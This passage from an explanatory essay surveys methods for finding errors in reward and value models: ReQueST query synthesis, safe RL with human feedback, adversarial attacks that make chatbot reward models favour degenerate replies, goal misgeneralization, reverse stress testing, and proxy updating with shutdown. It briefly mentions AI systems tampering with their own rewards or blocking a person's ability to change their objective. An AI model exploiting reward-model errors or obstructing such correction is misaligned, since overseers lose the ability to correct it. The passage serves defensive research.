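Reddy and colleagues, who used the trolley problem to show how easily labels can miss a difference in values, built an early method of this kind in 2019. They called it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has no candidate pool, because a program generates each query from scratch:

1. Record examples of behaviour without asking anyone to judge them, and train a generative model on the recordings. This model predicts how situations start and what each action leads to.
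2. Search for a hypothetical sequence of events that scores highly on one of four objectives. Repeat for the other three.
3. Ask a person to label each step of the four sequences as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far. It is an ensemble, in this case four neural networks that start from different random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the model treats as good and bad.

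In step 2, the program looks for the sequence τ that will

maximize J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where J is the objective and p(τ) is how probable the generative model considers the sequence. The second term penalizes implausibility. If λ is zero, the queries can be incomprehensible, and if it is very large, they are all ordinary. The table gives the four objectives, with a typical result from a driving game.

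| Objective | Reason for asking | Query in the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | The model may have overrated this behaviour | The car follows the road and turns |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour is rare in the existing data | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | The label is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge and slows down |
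| Novelty | Nothing similar has a label yet | The car stays still |

The first objective is the most relevant here because it runs the optimizer in advance and shows a person the result. In a simple navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The early labels were neutral near the start and good at the goal, which was further up and to the right. The model extrapolated that going past the goal in the same direction was even better, so the first high-reward queries were in the far corner. Labelling them neutral corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

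The team then moved the agent's starting point close to the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Two baselines collected their queries by acting in the original environment, where they almost never came near the trap. Their reward models detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Across the three tasks (navigation, the driving game and recognizing handwritten digits), ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines.

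The users in these experiments were simulated, and the team designed the navigation task as a sanity check that the method ought to pass. On digits and navigation, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, when the test conditions matched the training conditions. In the driving game, the conditions always matched and ReQueST still did better. Part of the benefit came from having a generator at all. Models trained on random samples from the same generator learned more slowly on digits and navigation, but fell clearly behind only in the driving game.

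On the digit task, the team used only the disagreement and novelty objectives. Novelty helped at first but later hurt, because images far apart by the chosen distance measure often showed the same digit. The search also depended on the generator's training data. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the team had trained the generator on all ten digits. If the team had trained it only on 5 to 9, the search would have had little chance of producing a recognizable 2.

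### Real people and a learned simulator

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with paid workers. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. The workers spent 160 hours exploring to provide data for the generator and 10 hours judging clips. They judged 500 random clips first, then 200 that the program had optimized for high or low predicted reward.

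Training caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes the workers made while exploring. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but it took more than 900 falls to learn to avoid them.

Removing every recording of a fall from the generator's data made no significant difference to safety. The workers had marked positions close to the edge as bad, so the agent kept away from the edge even though the generator had never shown anyone going over it. This works only if there are visible signs that danger is near. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, which can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Losing the power to repeal an arrangement may come with as little warning, since society can look much the same the day before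 and the day after.

They also assume people can recognize an unsafe state, or at least the states around it. They expect this to hold for current tasks but possibly not for future AI systems, which might interfere with their own rewards in ways nobody can recognize.

### Attacks on reward models for text

Research since then has applied the same idea to the reward models behind chatbots. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write replies that one reward model likes and another dislikes. Its objective is to

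maximize R₁(reply) − λ × R₂(reply), subject to R₁(reply) > the average for ordinary replies

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is a second one. More than 80% of attacks succeeded against three leading reward models. These models gave high scores to replies with no punctuation, for instance, or with random text in the middle. In a controlled test on 128 prompts, the attack succeeded every time, while the best of four alternatives reached 18.8%.

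The team then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and retrained. After two rounds the attack stopped working. A chatbot could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before it began to exploit the model's errors.

The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that a strange reply on which the two models disagree is a bad one. The team tested this assumption using a stronger reward model as a proxy for human judgement. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary replies (−0.05), but it predicted low quality well among the attack's replies (−0.70). The assumption is much less safe for described futures. A person should rate a future unlike anything in the data, because it might be wonderful.

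In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), Pathmanathan and Huang search for a reward model's errors one word at a time. They take a chatbot trained to write good replies and repeatedly choose, from its likely next words, the one that lowers the reward most. The result should be a good reply with an unfairly low score. To get bad replies with high scores, they use a chatbot trained to write bad replies and choose the words that raise the reward most. Retraining on such errors made reward models more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspellings, without reducing their accuracy on ordinary text.

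Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't require anyone to list the attributes that might mislead the reward model. But it clearly beat its baselines only at finding good replies with low scores. An optimizer is more likely to exploit bad replies with high scores, and the baselines found those about as well as the method did.

### Making rare cases count

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why random variation may not be enough. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If it is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the highest possible average score. Training that stops within 1% of the optimum can therefore produce a mouse that goes to the corner or one that goes to the cheese.

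Their remedy is to choose the training mazes by regret, which is the best possible score minus the score the mouse gets. A program that searches for high-regret mazes will keep placing the cheese outside the corner for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese there. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible, the mouse's score is within ε of the best score on any mixture of mazes from the same space. In experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they sometimes failed too.

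The same arithmetic applies to a value model. If 1% of the futures in the pool are irreversible and the model overrates each of them by five points, its average error rises by only 0.05 points. An accuracy test on random futures would hardly detect this.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the program can generate revealing mazes and that the reward is correct in them, but not that the designer knows in advance which mazes those are. They say a different approach may be necessary if every maze available before deployment has the cheese in the corner.

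### Working backwards from a failure

Foresight and finance have comparable methods, but these usually test a plan instead of a value model. In scenario discovery, analysts simulate a proposed policy in thousands of possible futures and record where it fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the failures, such as "demand grows by over 3% and rainfall drops by over 10%".

Suppose respondents rated all 81 futures and 12 failed, scoring below 4 out of 10. The description "automated systems and fast change" fits nine futures, and eight of those failed. It therefore covers two thirds of the failures, and 89% of the futures it fits are failures, compared with 15% of all 81. The designer now knows where to ask further questions. But the description can only use dimensions that the analysts recorded, so if another dimension is responsible, the failures will look scattered.

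A search for failures alone can return many versions of the same failure. In their study of climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, Carlsen and colleagues therefore chose a few simulated scenarios that both exposed weaknesses in a policy and differed from one another. They introduced the criteria one at a time to show how each affected the selection. A questionnaire designer could similarly find the 200 futures where the value model is most suspect, then choose nine varied ones from those. The robot-preference study used a similar method, shortlisting 200 informative questions before applying a DPP.

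Reverse stress testing starts from the loss. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, cite guidance from 2009 in which the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told banks to take an outcome such as insolvency and ask what could cause it. Their version of the problem is to

maximize p(s), subject to R(s) ≤ R*

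where s is a scenario, p(s) is its probability, R(s) is the bank's capital ratio in that scenario and R* is the level that counts as failure. The answer is the most probable way to fail. They also collect other scenarios that are nearly as probable, which may describe quite different events.

The European Central Bank announced an exercise of this kind for 2026, covering 110 banks. Each had to identify geopolitical events that could cost it at least 300 basis points of its core capital. (The formula in the paper sets R* at 97% of the starting ratio, which is a milder test. A bank that started at 15% would fail at 14.55%, whereas a loss of 300 basis points would take it to 12%.)

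Applied to a value model, the search would look for the most plausible future that the model scores highly but people would hate. People's true ratings are unknown, so the program can only propose candidates for them to judge. The program must also be able to vary the cause. Hurlin and colleagues had to add geopolitical risk to the scenario as a separate variable because earlier frameworks for reverse stress testing did not include it.

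### A portfolio that passes its stress test

*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) provides the clearest example of optimization along an unlisted dimension. In its simulated markets, four factors drive the value of a portfolio of stock options. The risk managers test only two, the level of the stock index and the general level of volatility, and assume that the others stay fixed. A trader who knows about all four wants to bet on one of the two untested factors.

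The trader maximizes the expected gain if the third factor rises, while keeping the result of each of the 49 stress tests within $3 of zero. Long positions are limited to $100. The resulting portfolio looks almost riskless to the risk managers. But the factors tend to move together, so when the first two move a lot, the third usually moves too. The true expected results of the 49 scenarios range from a loss of $20.47 to a gain of $7.39. When the trader also has to balance the portfolio against the third and fourth factors, the worst expected loss is $6.43.

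More scenarios built from the same two factors would not have exposed the bet, so the team uses past data to predict a range of results for each scenario. One method widens or narrows the range according to how often actual results have fallen outside it. In the worst scenario, the stress test shows a loss of $3.00, but this method gives a 90% range of −$32.1 to −$8.6. The other method gives more weight to past days that resemble the scenario. Its range of −$13.0 to $4.8 doesn't include even the expected loss, possibly because few past days were similar enough.

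Both methods gave wider ranges for the trader's portfolio than for the balanced one. When results vary more than the listed factors can explain, it is a sign that something is missing, even if nobody knows what. A questionnaire designer could look for the same sign in ratings of a single text. But the third factor had moved in the past, and the risk managers can compare a prediction with reality every day, whereas if all respondents assume reversibility, their ratings show no such sign.

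### Updating the proxy over time

A designer can also correct the proxy after the optimizer has started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model of an optimizer with limited resources. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the optimizer a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the optimizer off.

Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed gain is zero, achieved by switching the optimizer off immediately. Otherwise, it might destroy a large amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny improvement in a listed one before the first check. The paper therefore assumes that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it takes from unlisted attributes only what it needs to improve the listed ones.

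The person should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of resources). In the content recommendation example, these are the attributes in shortest supply. Suppose ad revenue is at 2, engagement quality at 3, content diversity at 6 and community well-being at 7. The proxy should consist of ad revenue and engagement quality, because lowering well-being by 0.1 frees enough resources to raise ad revenue by 0.32, so total utility rises by 0.22. If the proxy instead consisted of diversity and well-being, taking 0.1 from ad revenue would raise well-being by only 0.03.

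As the scarce attributes improve, others become scarcer, and the person updates the list. True utility rises at every stage if the optimizer moves slowly relative to the updates. If the proxy can include k attributes, this guarantee ends when the k + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If the optimizer can also keep every unlisted attribute constant, a proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes at each update eventually leads to the best possible state.

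These results require a person who has a complete list of the attributes, including those outside the proxy, and can rank them by sensitivity. The mathematics again doesn't fit an all-or-nothing attribute such as reversibility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the optimizer must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. An arrangement that nobody can repeal may interfere in this way, in which case the person could no longer update the proxy after the first mistake about reversibility.

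### The search applied to reversibility

In the reversibility example, the listed dimensions contribute up to 8 points and reversibility another 6, but a reversible future can score at most 5 on the listed dimensions. The value model has no information about reversibility and predicts 14 for the best combination of levels. Whether a search for high predicted reward reveals the mistake depends on what the program can generate and what the text mentions.

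| What the program searches | What the text says about repeal | Predicted value | Respondent's rating | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 81 original descriptions | nothing | 14 | 14 | none |
| A simulation of what can be achieved | nothing | 14 | 14 | none |
| A simulation of what can be achieved | voters can never repeal it | 14 | 8 | 6 points |

In the second row, the program has found the dangerous future, but the respondent still assumes that voters can repeal the arrangement. The problem appears only in the third row. The value model then needs an input for reversibility, because otherwise retraining would attribute the problem to the four listed levels. With that input, one round could be enough. The model would learn that reversibility is worth 6 points, and the next search would select a reversible future worth 11.

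The search succeeds in the third row because the simulation includes the fact that the best levels are unsustainable if voters can overturn them. For listed totals of 5 or less, both reversible and irreversible versions of a future are possible, and all four ReQueST objectives could miss the irreversible one. The two versions have the same predicted reward, so searching for high or low scores doesn't favor the irreversible version. The ensemble's members all lack the same input, so they don't disagree about the difference, just as disagreement between language models cannot reveal a flaw they all share. The texts are nearly identical, so the second version has little novelty. The plausibility penalty then favors the reversible version, which is more common in ordinary life.

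### Bringing in dimensions that nobody listed

One way to find a missing dimension is to ask respondents, after each rating, what they assumed that the text did not say, or what could make this future much worse without contradicting the text. The second question is a small reverse stress test. If 2% of people would mention reversibility, the chance that at least one does is 17% with nine respondents and 95% with 150. Someone has to read the answers, but one clear answer is enough to add a dimension.

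The first question works badly for the assumptions people take most for granted. Hardly anyone would report assuming that the air stays breathable, for example. The 2% is only an illustration, because there is little evidence on how many important dimensions such questions reveal for described futures.

Outside critics may notice assumptions that respondents and designers share. The designer could show them the futures that the value model scores highest, and pay them for any plausible version that the model scores highly but respondents then rate badly. The critics should know things the designer doesn't, as the trader in the portfolio example did. A constitutional lawyer would be more likely than a machine-learning researcher to ask who can repeal an arrangement. Routine reviews by the people who built the table seem less promising. The Norwegian planners' 2014 review changed nothing, and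 shortly afterwards the seizure of Crimea exposed a gap. This is only one case, and outsiders might have missed the gap too.

The designer can also randomize background details. A language model could propose 200 facts that a description might mention, from the length of the working week to whether courts can strike down a law. A program then adds ten of them at random to each of 1,000 texts, so each fact appears in about 50. If ratings of comparable texts have a standard deviation of two points, the estimated effect of each fact has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If adding "voters can never repeal this arrangement" changed ratings by five points, the effect would be obvious, even if nobody had suspected that this fact mattered. The method can only detect the effects of facts on the list.

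In a test of 200 facts at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would appear to matter by chance. Adding ten facts to a text also makes it longer, so readers may skim past the important one. The designer should therefore treat the results as suggestions and retest the largest effects on new respondents with pairs of texts that differ in only one fact.
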